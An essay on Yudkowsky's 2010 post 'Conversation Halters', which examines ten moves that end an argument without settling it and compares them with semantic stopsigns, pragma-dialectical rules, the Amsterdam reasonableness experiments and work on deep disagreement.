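# Conversation halters: Yudkowsky's list of moves that end an argument without settling it

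## The 2010 post and the ten moves it lists

A conversation halter is a move in an argument meant to cut off debate instead of answering the point at issue. For example, replying to a criticism with "no one can know that" makes the criticism awkward to repeat without showing why it is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term on 20 February 2010 in *Conversation Halters*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its errors. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is, according to MIRI's biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a founding researcher of AI alignment, which is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

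Yudkowsky was working on a book when he noticed that he had collected a number of these moves, which he first called "stonewalls". He took some of them from his earlier posts on the definitions of words, which is why three of the ten examples are about definitions. The examples are one line each, and he offers no transcripts and no count of how often people say such things. The list therefore rests on one person's observations, and readers have to judge it by whether they recognise the moves.

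### The ten appeals

The first move is the *appeal to permanent unknowability*. A believer who is asked why God allowed smallpox answers that no one can know the mind of God. In Yudkowsky's secular example, someone says that nothing can distinguish among the interpretations of quantum mechanics (rival accounts of what the theory's equations mean about the world), so we'll never know. Yudkowsky replies that the rules for reasoning under uncertainty still determine a correct probability for a given state of knowledge. If someone rolls a die on the deck of a ship and it bounces overboard, nobody will ever learn whether it showed a six, but the right probability is still one in six, and anyone who offers even odds is making a mistake.

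Yudkowsky thinks anyone who knows these rules can easily refute the appeal, but that seems too quick for his own quantum example. Where two interpretations predict the same result for every experiment, the choice between them depends entirely on judgments about which is simpler, and people differ on that. One commenter defended a milder version of the appeal for this case, that the answer is unknowable given the theories we have now. Even so, people can argue about simplicity, and a question being hard to settle doesn't mean they have to stop discussing it. Yudkowsky doesn't suggest that continuing would be socially offensive here. The obstacle is practical, because the person who wants to continue probably has to teach the other one probability first, and the other has just shown no interest in learning.

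The *appeal to humility* is much the same move in a different tone of voice. Yudkowsky takes "How can we know?" to mean "How can *you* know?", asked by someone who doesn't much want to find out, though it sounds like a shared admission of ignorance. He says that in most cases people can gather evidence that bears on the question, and in the rest they can extrapolate from known facts or use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation. But after the appeal to humility, anyone who tries to explain this will seem guilty of pride.

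The *appeal to egalitarianism*, "No one's opinion is better than anyone else's", makes continuing to argue an offence against the equality of the group. Yudkowsky doesn't explain what is wrong with this argument, presumably because he thinks it obvious. The speaker assumes that because people are equal, their beliefs must be equally good. If one engineer says a bridge will carry ten tonnes at most and another says forty, both deserve a hearing, but they can't both be right. Yudkowsky treats the *appeal to common guilt*, "everyone is irrational now and then", as a subspecies of the same move, since it implies that whoever keeps arguing is claiming to be better than everybody else. Everyone does make mistakes, but that doesn't show whether this particular belief is one of them, and if anything it is a reason to check.

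"You can't possibly know how I feel!" is the *appeal to inner privacy*. Yudkowsky grants that the statement is often true, but objects that the exact details of someone's feelings are rarely what the dispute is about. The speaker is using the privacy of those feelings to block arguments on another subject. A commenter had seen the line only where feelings were the subject, for instance when one person accuses another of bad intentions, and asked for an example from outside that setting. The request is fair, and the post has no example that meets it. One might be a patient who answers a doctor's figures on the risks of a treatment with "you can't know what it's like to be ill". The doctor may well not know, but that doesn't change the figures, and a doctor who repeats them now looks callous.

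Yudkowsky's example of the *appeal to personal freedom* is "I can define a word any way I want!", which implies that anyone who keeps arguing is infringing on the speaker's civil rights. The better-known "I have a right to my opinion" also fits, but it comes from a commenter rather than Yudkowsky's text. In both versions the speaker defends a freedom that nobody has attacked, since a right to hold an opinion protects a person from punishment for it but not from criticism.

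The *appeal to arbitrariness* is closely tied to that example. It claims that a matter such as the definition of a word is arbitrary, so there is nothing to discuss. Yudkowsky answers that what people are motivated to argue about is generally not arbitrary. Either unstated criteria govern the choice or the word's connotations have consequences, and if neither is true, the topic is probably just meaningless. For example, whether a driver for a ride-hailing firm is an "employee" is a question about a word, but in many countries sick pay and the minimum wage depend on the answer. One extreme case from commenters was naming a random set of things "flutzpah", a truly arbitrary definition that nobody would ever have a use for. Another was calling lobsters "ducks", which would invalidate every inference people draw from the word "duck".

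One reader asked how personal freedom differs from two other moves on the list, since "everyone may hold their own opinion" sounds like egalitarianism and "I can define words as I like" sounds like arbitrariness. The content does overlap, but people who keep arguing face a different accusation after each move. After an appeal to egalitarianism, they are accused of an affront to equality, and after an appeal to personal freedom, of an affront to liberty. After an appeal to arbitrariness, the suggestion is only that they are wasting everyone's time. Yudkowsky seems to have sorted the moves partly by bad reasoning and partly by social penalty, and he never says which is the list's organising principle.

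The next move is the *appeal to inescapable assumptions*, the argument that because everybody has to assume something, everybody is free to assume whatever they want. Yudkowsky replies that some assumptions about the physical world are right and others wrong, and choosing an opinion does not change which. In mathematics people do choose axioms, but once they have chosen enough of them to specify a subject, the theorems follow by logic. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees under Euclid's axioms and to less under those of hyperbolic geometry. A mathematician can choose which geometry to study, but not what follows from its axioms or which geometry fits the space we live in.

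This entry set off a long dispute in the comments. Critics objected, with good reason, that some arguments do come down to assumptions, and that pointing this out is then the honest next step. One of them added that people can still compare assumptions by how useful, simple, general and fruitful they are and how much they predict, so the conversation can continue. Defenders of the entry replied that Yudkowsky was targeting only people who declare that they no longer have to defend their assumptions because assumptions differ. The entry holds up on that reading, but it means that saying "we're starting from different assumptions" can open or end a discussion, depending on what the speaker is willing to do next.

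Yudkowsky's first example of the *appeal to unquestionable authority* is citing a dictionary definition to settle an argument, although the real issue would rarely change if an editor at Merriam-Webster had written a different entry. More often, the person acts indignant that anyone would dare argue with the dictionary, or with "Professor Picklepumper of Harvard University", which makes continuing the argument seem insolent. Yudkowsky allows that the most solid and most replicated science comes close to making other evidence pointless. He also makes a point about probability, which he doesn't explain, that one expects to find strong evidence on at most one side of a factual question.

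Evidence favours one hypothesis over its rival by a factor of *k* when it is *k* times as probable under the first as under the second. Any finding that favours a false hypothesis over the true one by at least *k* to 1 is therefore at most 1/*k* as probable under the true hypothesis as under the false one. The probabilities of all such findings under the false hypothesis add up to no more than 1, so their probabilities under the true one add up to no more than 1/*k*. The chance of meeting evidence that favours the false hypothesis by a factor of at least 100 is thus at most one in a hundred. If an authority is right, there is little need for indignation on its behalf, because strong evidence against it will seldom turn up. If such evidence does turn up, that is a reason to re-examine the authority.

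The last move is the *appeal to absolute certainty*. Yudkowsky says that ending the debate this way would do no harm if the person did have a source of absolute certainty, but people usually don't. A commenter described the reverse move, in which someone gets a 99% confident opponent to admit to being less than certain and then treats the admission as a retreat, which avoids the disagreement just as well.

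The ten moves do not include faith, any appeal to the burden of proof (the duty to support a claim when someone questions it), or "Let's agree to disagree". A commenter proposed the last of these as an "appeal to harmony", which treats anyone who keeps arguing as quarrelsome.

### The common signal, and the reasons he accepts for stopping

Yudkowsky says each appeal is flawed in its own way, but he mostly wants readers to notice what they have in common, which he calls a "cognitive traffic signal" to halt the debate. Halting a debate is different from being a bad argument, and many bad arguments don't halt debate. For example, one commenter suggested adding to the list the argument that we don't yet know whether the earth is warming and so should do nothing hasty. Another pointed out that anyone can answer this on the spot by producing the evidence.

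Another exchange in the comments was about whether ordinary arguments count as conversation halters. One commenter imagined a television debate about regulation in which the first speaker cites an economic study, the second replies that the poor are getting unequal access, and the first responds with individual freedom. The commenter compared these to the appeals to authority, egalitarianism and personal freedom on Yudkowsky's list. A second commenter replied that each speaker in the debate is giving a reason for a policy, which the other can weigh, while the appeal to egalitarianism on the list only gives a reason to stop comparing views. The first commenter agreed and withdrew the comparison. A third reader still thought the border blurry and dependent on intent, context and tone, and that is a real weakness of the idea. Yudkowsky defines these moves as *attempts* to cut off debate, and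 an attempt needs an intention. He infers the intention from the words, saying that the person who asks "How can we know?" doesn't want to know, and that the person who pleads unknowability is probably trying to end the discussion. Sometimes that inference will be right, but he gives no way to tell when.

Yudkowsky says that, in general, someone may stop arguing when the information is so strong, or the coverage so complete, that further debate has no point. He gives three stopping conditions.

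- **Decisive replicated evidence.** A truly definite series of repeated experiments can settle an issue, pending really surprising new results. His example of such a surprise is Einstein's general relativity, which overturned Newton's law of gravity.
- **An improbable claim whose advocates keep failing to support it.** The claim must be grossly improbable to begin with, and its advocates must have had repeated opportunities to confirm it.
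- **No time left.**

Arithmetic supports the condition about improbable claims. Suppose the odds against a man being psychic start at a million to one, and that a real psychic would pass a fair test nine times out of ten, while an ordinary person would almost always fail. Each failure then multiplies the odds against him by about ten, so after three failures they are near a billion to one. The calculation works only because a real psychic would probably have passed. When advocates could not have produced the evidence even if they were right, its absence counts for little, and the condition does not apply.

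Yudkowsky also writes that the conditions for stopping are "rarely if ever met". This can't be true of the third condition, running out of time, which happens in nearly every argument and has nothing to do with how strong the information is. The strict standard applies to the other two conditions because they are reasons to think a question is closed, while running out of time is a reason to leave it open.

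Whichever reason applies, he asks people to state it outright instead of using one of the ten appeals. Someone who says "I have a train to catch" concedes nothing and can resume the conversation later. Someone who says "Five laboratories have replicated this" makes a claim that can be checked. "Who's to say, really?" gives the other person nothing to check and no time to resume, and it implies that the question itself was at fault.

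Yudkowsky did not treat the list of ten as complete. Four days later, he also called it a conversation halter to say "Outside view!", meaning that a forecast should rest on how similar past cases turned out.

### Semantic stopsigns

Yudkowsky marked the 2010 post as related to two earlier ones. One was about logical rudeness, a term he had borrowed for breaches of cooperative debate. The other, *Semantic Stopsigns* (2007), is the source of the traffic signal. It opens with a child asking where a rock came from. An adult traces it back to the boulder in the village, the mountain, the bones of the giant Ymir, and finally the great abyss, then tells the child never to ask where the abyss came from.

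A semantic stopsign is a word or phrase that a person treats as a final answer, so they do not ask the obvious next question. Yudkowsky's main example is the First Cause, or what started the chain of causes. Physicists trace events back to the Big Bang, but that leaves open why the Big Bang happened and where the laws of physics came from. If the universe is a computer simulation, the same question applies to the laws of the world that runs the computer. Some people then say "God!" and feel that they have answered, though where God came from is just as obvious a question. He argues that calling God uncaused explains no more than saying "time began with the Big Bang".

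Yudkowsky credits the idea to Jonathan Wallace, publisher of the online magazine *The Ethical Spectacle*. In *Morality and Truth*, Wallace recalls a November 1995 issue in which he examined God "as a moral and semantic stopsign". In *Morality and Ice Cream*, he writes that in an age of science God is a codeword for "stop asking questions". After a woman whose baby had died wrote to him, Wallace decided that talking people out of believing in God was often not a kindness. From then on, he thanked believers who wrote to him but declined to debate them. He stopped openly and for a reason, without pretending that the question was unanswerable.

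Yudkowsky's secular example is an acquaintance who answers every hard question about new technology with "Liberal democracy!", including whether the state should supervise parents who choose their children's genes. He treats anyone who then asks how well liberal democracies have handled problems this tricky, or what happens if one does something stupid, as an autocrat or worse. Yudkowsky points out that if someone had proposed handing the matter over to the Coca-Cola corporation, the same man would immediately have asked why, what the company would do, and whether it had done well on such problems before. Replacing the favored answer with a name the person has no attachment to works as a general test of which questions they have stopped asking.

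Several commenters thought this unfair to democracy, which has arguably done better on hard problems than anything else people have tried. They may be right about democracy, but someone who cites its record is answering the next question, which the acquaintance in the story wouldn't let anyone ask. A deeper objection concerns Yudkowsky's test for a stopsign, which is failure to consider the obvious next question. One commenter replied that nobody can pursue every question in a lifetime of seventy-odd years, so the test should be refusal to consider it. That would excuse people who are merely busy, but it would also excuse people who have never noticed that there is a next question, and Yudkowsky surely had them in mind too.

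A person uses a stopsign to end their own questioning and a halter to try to end someone else's. Yudkowsky doesn't draw the line this sharply, and the democrat in his example has stopped wondering and also scolds those who haven't. Wallace met the same mixture in a gun control debate on a libertarian mailing list. He concluded that the real issue was whether natural rights exist, but most of his opponents refused to discuss it because they held the answer to be self-evident. Still, people often do only one of these. Someone can rely on "God" as an answer for years without interrupting anybody, and a tired debater can say "who's to say?" while still privately thinking about the question.

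In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky also warns readers not to turn "Oh, it's just a stopsign!" into a new all-purpose reply to things they dislike. The 2010 post has no such warning. He writes that a word is a stopsign only through its effect on a particular person, as "intelligence" once was for him, and that strong feelings about a word don't make it one. *Semantic Stopsign*, an entry by Nesov and PeerInfinity in the community's wiki, loses this point by defining a stopsign as a meaningless, generic explanation that gives the illusion of an answer, which places the fault in the phrase itself. Conversation halters need the same caution, perhaps more, because they come as a list of phrases to match against. Someone who answers "you can't know how I feel" with "that's a conversation halter" has not shown that feelings were beside the point, and may have ended the conversation themselves.

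Long before LessWrong, Lifton (1961) described the thought-terminating cliché in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, a psychiatrist's study of "brainwashing" in China. The term refers to a short, definitive-sounding phrase that reduces a complex human problem to something easy to memorise and repeat. For example, "bourgeois mentality" was used to dismiss any wish to explore other ideas. Lifton was writing about language that a controlling movement imposes on its members, whereas Yudkowsky writes about two people in an ordinary argument, but Lifton also observed that every group has some language of this kind.

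Yudkowsky mentions neither Lifton nor the academic study of argumentation. A commenter criticized him for this, naming the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and calling the subject "heavily-trodden territory". Argumentation scholars already had a rule against much of what Yudkowsky describes. Under the freedom rule of pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation, the parties to a dispute may not prevent each other from advancing or doubting a standpoint.

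## The case that cutting off debate is a fault in itself

Unlike most bad arguments, a conversation halter penalises anyone who answers it. In *Conversation Halters*, Yudkowsky writes that his ten appeals are dodgy as arguments and "become dodgier still" when seen as attempts to stop further debate. The case against them is strongest if reasoning badly and penalising the reply that would expose the bad reasoning are two separate faults.

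People can also obstruct a debate without committing any clear fallacy. Yudkowsky gives two examples in his earlier post *Logical Rudeness*. One person defends a claim with an argument, switches to a different one when the first starts to fail, and later switches back, conceding nothing. Another first claims that God answers prayers, then says under questioning that God is an impersonal beauty of the universe, without admitting that the claim has changed. In both cases the critic's careful refutation makes no difference.

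Cutting off debate is a fault in itself because people are often wrong and often find out from their critics. It is a fault even when the speaker happens to be right, just as driving with closed eyes is reckless even if the road turns out to be empty. Yudkowsky would make an exception for a person with absolute certainty, who would have nothing to learn from a reply.

The appeals also suit almost any position. "No one can know the mind of God" works equally well for someone who thinks smallpox was a punishment and someone who thinks it was a test of faith. If people would say it whichever view were true, the listener learns nothing from it about which one is.

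It is less clear how much a halter obstructs discussion. One commenter on the post had found that a puzzled "How so?" or "Really?" usually gets the discussion going again, perhaps because it invites the other person to explain instead of defending themselves. If that works for most people, halters do little harm. But asking takes some nerve, and a junior doctor who has just heard "How dare you argue with the professor?" may not have it.

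### What "no one can know" leaves out

The claim "No one can know whether a large earthquake will strike next year" is true if knowing means being certain, but we can still estimate the probability. Suppose a region has had twelve large earthquakes in the past century, an average of 0.12 a year. If they strike independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−0.12, or about 89%, so the chance of at least one next year is about 11%.

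Now suppose geologists notice a swarm of small tremors, which is three times as likely in years with a large earthquake as in other years. Before the tremors, the odds of a large earthquake were about 0.128 to 1. Seeing the tremors multiplies those odds by three, to about 0.38 to 1, or a probability of about 28%.

That difference can change a decision. Suppose closing an old bridge for the year costs a town one million euros and would save it five million if an earthquake struck. Closing the bridge pays only if the chance of an earthquake that year is above 20%, so the council should leave it open at 11% and close it at 28%. A councillor who ended the discussion with "no one can know" would be right that no one can be certain, but would keep the others from hearing the estimate they needed to decide.

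A defender of the phrase can reply that these numbers are less certain than they look. Twelve earthquakes is a small sample, and a long-run rate of anywhere from about 6 to 21 a century could easily have produced it. Even before considering the warning sign, that puts next year's chance between 6% and 19%. If geologists have seen the sign only a few times, it might be worthless, or it might be six times as likely in earthquake years as in other years. Combining the extremes gives a range from 6% to 58%, which includes the council's threshold of 20%, so the council can't use the estimate to decide what to do about the bridge.

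This reply does justify saying "our estimate is too rough to decide about the bridge". A listener can then ask how wide the range is or look for older records. The town can also still make other decisions. If strapping down water heaters is worth the money at any chance above 1%, the town should do it, because even the lowest estimate is higher than that. The reply doesn't justify saying "no one can know", which would apply to the water heaters as much as to the bridge. That phrase is closer to fair when there is no record to count from, for example on whether anyone will speak English in the year 4000. Reasonable estimates may then differ so much that they guide hardly any decision, but the speaker can still say so and explain why.

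### The rules of a critical discussion

Long before Yudkowsky, the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst took a similar view of obstruction. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, which they set out in a 1984 book, starts from the idea that a critical discussion aims to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits of the arguments. A fallacy is any move that hinders this by breaking the rules of the discussion. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) divides such a discussion into four stages: people bring the disagreement into the open, agree on their starting points and on who defends what, argue, and decide what the arguments have shown. On this account, a person can commit a fallacy before anyone has given an argument, whereas older accounts treated fallacies as errors of logic.

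Two of the theory's ten rules matter most here. The freedom rule protects both advancing a standpoint and doubting it, because people can't resolve a disagreement that nobody has voiced. The second rule requires anyone who advances a standpoint to defend it if asked.

A person can break the freedom rule by declaring a standpoint sacrosanct, so that nobody may doubt it. *Fallacies (1)*, a textbook chapter that teaches these rules, gives the example of someone who will discuss the style and layout of a new kitchen but not whether to have one. A person can also break the rule by declaring a standpoint taboo, so that nobody may advance it. In the chapter's example, nobody may say that Grandmother shouldn't have remarried, because one shouldn't speak ill of the dead.

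Yudkowsky's ten appeals match the rules unevenly.

| Appeal | Nearest violation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent unknowability | Making one's own standpoint immune to criticism | Good if the speaker has made a claim |
| Humility | None, because "How can we know?" expresses doubt | Poor |
| Egalitarianism | Declaring every standpoint sacrosanct | Good |
| Common guilt | A personal attack of the "you too" type | Fair |
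| Inner privacy | Defending a standpoint with irrelevant material | Good if feelings are not the issue |
| Personal freedom | Declaring one's own standpoint sacrosanct | Good |
| Arbitrariness | None at first, because the speaker denies that there is anything to resolve | Poor |
| Inescapable assumptions | Treating something as an agreed starting point when it isn't | Fair |
| Unquestionable authority | Misusing an argument from authority | Good |
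| Absolute certainty | Giving a personal guarantee instead of a defence | Good |

The appeal to arbitrariness fits the rules badly because they are for people who have a difference of opinion, and the speaker says there isn't one. But "this definition is arbitrary" is itself a standpoint, so the speaker has to defend it if asked, and breaks a rule only by refusing. Yudkowsky is stricter, since he objects to the signal to stop even if nobody has asked anything.

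The appeal to humility is harder to fault because the freedom rule protects doubt, and "How can we know?" is a doubt. *The burden of criticism* (Van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) proposes a duty that would apply to it. In the paper's example, Bruce says a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure, and Bruce asks why she doubts the investigation. Van Laar and Krabbe think Bruce still owes an argument, but that Wilma should normally answer him if she can, because her reason would show him what he has to address. She might, for instance, suspect that an organism could be using arsenic instead of phosphorus. Under this proposal, anyone may ask "How can we know?" but should then say what makes the matter doubtful. Someone who only wants to end the conversation will probably have no answer ready.

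Pragma-dialectics also doesn't require listeners to guess what the speaker intends, which is a difficulty in Yudkowsky's account. *Fallacies (1)* points out that people don't always obstruct a discussion on purpose, and counts the obstruction as a violation either way. A listener only has to judge whether the move hinders resolving the disagreement.

The theory avoids that difficulty but covers less, because it counts a move as a fallacy only where people are trying to resolve a difference of opinion. Plenty of talk has no such aim. Someone who says "who's to say?" over dinner, when nobody wanted to settle anything, has broken no rule. The chapter advises treating doubtful cases as real arguments, which is a sensible default for a textbook but may be tiresome in casual conversation. So the theory supports calling obstruction a fault in itself only among people who are trying to settle something.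 Even then, the chapter excuses people from defending a standpoint again if they have already defended it successfully against the same critic and nothing has changed, or if the critic refuses to follow the rules.

### Demanding proof from the other side

The appeals to permanent unknowability and absolute certainty can evade the burden of proof by excusing the speaker from defending a claim. People can also stop a debate by shifting the burden to the other side, which none of the ten appeals does. According to *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010), Gaskins wrote in 1992 that "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong" was becoming a common style of public argument. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) gives an example. A says that journalists get more subjective every day. B asks why, and A tells B to show that they are as objective as they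 used to be. B never claimed that they were, so only A has a claim to defend.

When both people have made claims, both must defend them, and they only have to settle who goes first. By custom, the person who wants a change or disputes an accepted belief goes first, but the other person must still defend their own claim afterward. Fairness sometimes reverses the order. *Fallacies (1)* describes a woman who believes her ex-husband's income has risen and wants more alimony. She would normally have to prove the rise, but bank privacy makes that very hard for her, so in practice the judge has the man, who has the evidence, disclose his financial records.

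Yudkowsky criticised the opposite practice, demanding evidence that the other side could not possibly have, in *You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof* and its appendices, *Demands for Particular Proof*. He posted the essay on 15 February 2010, five days before the list of halters. His main example is a creationist who dismisses all the evidence for evolution because nobody has ever seen apes evolving into humans. Probability theory seems to support the creationist slightly, because if a video of this happening would make evolution more probable, the lack of one must make it less probable.

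Yudkowsky shows that the missing video is no longer evidence against evolution once one knows that nobody has a camera that can film the past. Suppose a woman is 90% sure of evolution and thinks there is a 10% chance that such a camera exists. If the camera exists and evolution is true, there would be a video. When she learns that there is no video, her confidence should fall only to 89%. If she then learns that there is no camera, it should return to 90%, because without a camera there would be no video whether or not evolution was true. The creationist already knows that there is no camera, so the missing video shouldn't count at all.

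In the appendices, Yudkowsky extends this to cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperature in the hope that future technology can revive them. He thinks that refusing to take cryonics seriously until someone has revived a patient is like refusing to board a plane until it has landed. He is right that the lack of a revival today is no evidence against cryonics, since its advocates never said that today's technology could do it, but it is no evidence for cryonics either. Someone who has read the arguments, puts the chance of revival at one in a thousand and decides not to pay for it has not demanded any particular proof. Accusing that person of doing so would avoid the question of whether the estimate is about right.

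One commenter defended asking for particular proof, having found it useful in disagreements to ask what would convince the other person. If the person asks for a video of the distant past, one can explain why that is a bad standard. Some people who doubt evolution ask to see a dog give birth to a cat, which would contradict the theory, so the request shows what they have misunderstood. On this view, the demand does harm when the person making it ignores everything else. Another commenter knew programmers who refused to write automated tests for their code until academic studies proved that testing always saves time, even though they could have tried it on their own projects.

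### The Amsterdam experiments

From 1996 to 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and their colleagues ran experiments to test whether ordinary people, and not just academics, share these rules. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) covers six of these experiments, with Dutch secondary-school pupils, most of them 17. Each pupil read 48 invented dialogues and rated the second speaker's reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The reply broke the freedom rule in 36 of the dialogues.

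The researchers made the two groups of replies look alike. In one personal attack, someone who praises Fords is told, "You don't know the first thing about cars". In a matching dialogue that breaks no rule, a scientist boasts of an honest record and is told he has twice been caught tampering with results. This reply is just as personal, but it bears on his claim. The personal attacks that broke the rule averaged 3.75, and the acceptable replies averaged 5.29.

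The pupils were harsher on replies that declared a standpoint taboo. In one item, a speaker recommends research on human cloning and the other replies, "Shut up! For me, cloning of people is absolutely taboo." Van Eemeren and Garssen report a mean rating of 2.79 for such replies, against 5.14 for acceptable replies in the same study. For replies that declared a standpoint sacrosanct, the means were 2.68 and 5.67. The effect sizes, 0.46 for taboo and 0.52 for sacrosanct, are large. After removing differences between generally strict and generally lenient pupils, whether the reply broke the rule accounted for about half of the variation in these ratings.

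"Shut up!" is also rude, so the pupils may have been rating politeness. The researchers anticipated this and put rude phrases such as "Are you out of your mind?" into the acceptable replies too, and those replies still scored above the midpoint. They also set the dialogues in scientific, political and domestic discussions. They reasoned that pupils who cared about politeness would judge science and politics alike, because both are formal, while pupils who cared about argument would be strictest about science. The pupils were strictest about the scientific discussions and equally strict about the political and domestic ones. This test is weaker than it looks, because people may expect better manners from scientists than from politicians.

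The researchers also asked 24 pupils to explain some of their ratings in writing. Of the 288 answers, 170 could be interpreted, and the rest were blank or too vague to classify. Among those 170, 86% concerned the quality of the argument and 11% politeness, so only about half of all the answers clearly support the researchers' reading. When they repeated the study in Spain, politeness accounted for 33% of the interpretable answers, and for dialogues at home it came up as often as the quality of the argument. Spanish participants still rated the violations lower, at 3.54 against 4.97. Rudeness probably explains part of the low scores, and more in some countries than in others, but it's unlikely to explain all of them.

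Pupils also objected to evading the burden of proof, though they seem to have been fairly sensitive to who owed a proof. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* describes a study in which 70 of them rated how reasonable it was for people to refuse to defend their side of a dispute. The mean rating was 2.72 when neither side had custom or common belief behind it. It rose to about 3.5 when the person refusing was defending an accepted belief or the existing state of affairs, such as a speed limit of 120 that someone else wanted to raise to 150. When the person had been accused of something, such as cheating on a partner, pupils found the refusal as reasonable as any normal reply.

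It is harder to say how the pupils would have judged Yudkowsky's list, because the taboo replies were blunt refusals, while most of his ten appeals sound modest or fair. The closest thing to a soft version in the experiments is the indirect threat, which the speaker presents as concern for the other person's safety. Indirect threats averaged 3.72, just under the midpoint of 4, compared with 1.86 for direct ones. The "you too" reply, which is the closest match to "everyone is irrational now and then", was the only violation that pupils put on the reasonable side, at 4.45, although they rejected it in scientific discussions.

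Van Eemeren and Garssen think disguise explains such results. In later experiments, people were more lenient towards a threat that could pass for advice, and towards an insult that looked like a fair reply to someone posing as an expert. If disguise is the explanation, a polite halter may obstruct a debate better than "Shut up!", because the listener doesn't notice that anything is wrong. But softer wording may leave more room to answer, in which case the lenient ratings are partly correct. These experiments measured only what readers thought of each kind of reply. Finding out which effect it has would require measuring how often people go on arguing afterwards.

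## The case that stopping is often reasonable

The Dutch pupils judged invented dialogues in which nobody was tired, short of time or afraid of losing a friend. Real arguments have to end at some point, and several commenters on *Conversation Halters* thought people use the ten appeals mostly to end them. One wrote that people often use the appeals to leave a conversation without losing face. Another gave lack of time and dislike of an aggressive tone as reasons to stop, and neither involves protecting a belief.

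### Leaving without losing face

One commenter advised anyone who often meets conversation halters to "consider the hypothesis that you are doing something wrong". Another recalled that many of his own arguments used to end in disputes about definitions, because he and his friends argued to win status. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, since three of his ten examples are about definitions. But how often someone meets halters also depends on the subject. Someone who questions people's religion, however politely, will hear "no one can know" more often than someone who discusses gardening. A fairer check is whether other people who raise the same subject get the same replies.

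People who want to leave a conversation seldom say so, even when nobody is arguing. Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) reports a study of 932 conversations by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and colleagues. Just over 800 people answered a survey about their most recent conversation, usually with a spouse, relative or friend. Another 252 talked in a laboratory, each paired with a stranger, for as long as they liked up to 45 minutes. About two-thirds of the people in each group remembered feeling ready to stop at some point. Among the strangers, only about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted, and 30% ended when at least one did. In 46%, both had wanted to stop sooner. The researchers think people hid their wishes to be polite, so neither person knew what the other wanted.

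The study suggests that "I'd like to stop now" is hard to say even when nothing is at stake. It doesn't show that people are desperate to escape, since the chats were mostly friendly and the strangers would on average have liked almost a minute more. Saying it is probably harder in an argument, because leaving can look like conceding. Students interviewed about political conversations for *When Politics Gets Personal* often avoided saying it. One shrugged or rolled his eyes, and another knew from a look that it was "time to drop it".

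Some of the phrases that commenters wanted to add to Yudkowsky's list are also ways to leave an argument. One commenter thought "Let's agree to disagree" was the clearest case of a move people make for social reasons, when an argument isn't making progress. Someone who says it at least admits that a disagreement remains, whereas "No one's opinion is better than anyone else's" implies that there is nothing to disagree about.

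Another commenter proposed "You could be right", which he called fogging because the speaker neither contests the point nor accepts it. He recommended it for conversations where the facts aren't what matters, and it does no harm as a reply to an uncle who thinks his nephew should have become a dentist. But when a manager says it to an assistant who has found a mistake in the budget, it can mean "You're wrong, and I don't have to explain why". The manager could avoid this by adding "I need to think about this more". Someone in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Logical Rudeness* admitted to leaving good counterarguments unanswered because that longer reply seemed empty, but others told him it showed progress.

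"Go and look it up" is harder to excuse. The speaker claims the evidence is on their side and leaves the other person to find it. As one commenter pointed out, someone who has to refute megabytes of text before continuing is doing nearly all the work. Linking to the exact passage that already deals with the point is much fairer.

Yudkowsky wants people to give their real reason for stopping. That is easy when they have a train to catch, but much harder when the reason is "you've been shouting for ten minutes" or "I don't think you'll ever change your mind", because saying either tends to start a second argument. One commenter thought it almost impossible to leave a deteriorating argument without being somewhat dishonest, and may well be right.

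But people can choose what to be dishonest about. Someone who invents an early meeting misleads others about their morning, while someone who says that no one can know whether a drug works misleads them about the drug, and a listener who believes the claim might stop taking the drug. The invented meeting is also no less polite. So the need to save face explains why people want a way out, but not why they would need one of the ten appeals.

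Frankness sometimes works too. When one commenter found himself arguing about science that nobody present knew, he would say, "Neither of us knows what we're talking about. Let's change the subject." People usually agreed at once, probably partly because he included himself.

The other person can make leaving easier too. A commenter on *Logical Rudeness* had won many arguments by whittling down his opponents' positions, but found that pressing them to admit defeat undid his progress. When he let them leave with their dignity intact, their views tended to shift over time, and once or twice someone argued to him for the position he had urged two months earlier. Another commenter replied that people who never feel defeated go back to the claim they couldn't defend. Both patterns seem believable. Waiting does little harm if the subject is free will, but a nurse who thinks a doctor has prescribed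 ten times the right dose can't wait two months.

### Disputes that run out of shared ground

People also stop because they have nothing left to appeal to that the other person accepts. The philosopher Robert Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted in 2005) explains how this can happen, starting with an argument about shopping. One person wants to pick up the fish last. The other objects that the ice cream would melt. The first says traffic is terrible at this hour, and the other replies that it's Saturday. Each reply is persuasive only because both people know the local roads and don't want the ice cream to melt. They would also agree on how to settle most questions of fact, as baseball fans do when they consult the record book.

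Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the principles that people normally argue from. One of his examples is quotas that reserve places for members of a minority. Opponents say that quotas help individuals who have suffered no discrimination and burden individuals who never profited from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another as a group, so the wronged group has a claim to redress. The two sides can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups have moral claims. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure could resolve such a clash.

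If Fogelin is right, "we're starting from different assumptions" sometimes accurately describes why an argument has stalled. But his essay doesn't justify saying so in the first five minutes. He doesn't claim that deep disagreements are common, and he says a dispute can be heated, or impossible to settle because somebody is stubborn, without being deep. A deep disagreement persists even after people have answered the ordinary criticisms and agreed on the facts, so they have to argue for a while to find out whether they have one.

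Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, objected to Fogelin that people can arrive at shared beliefs by arguing, so they don't need to begin with enough of them to settle the matter. As they argue, they discover weaknesses in their own view and strengths in the other, and find positions that both can accept for now. Lugg thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that the quota dispute would become resolvable. People are still arguing about it forty years later, which counts a little against his optimism, although he didn't say how long it would take.

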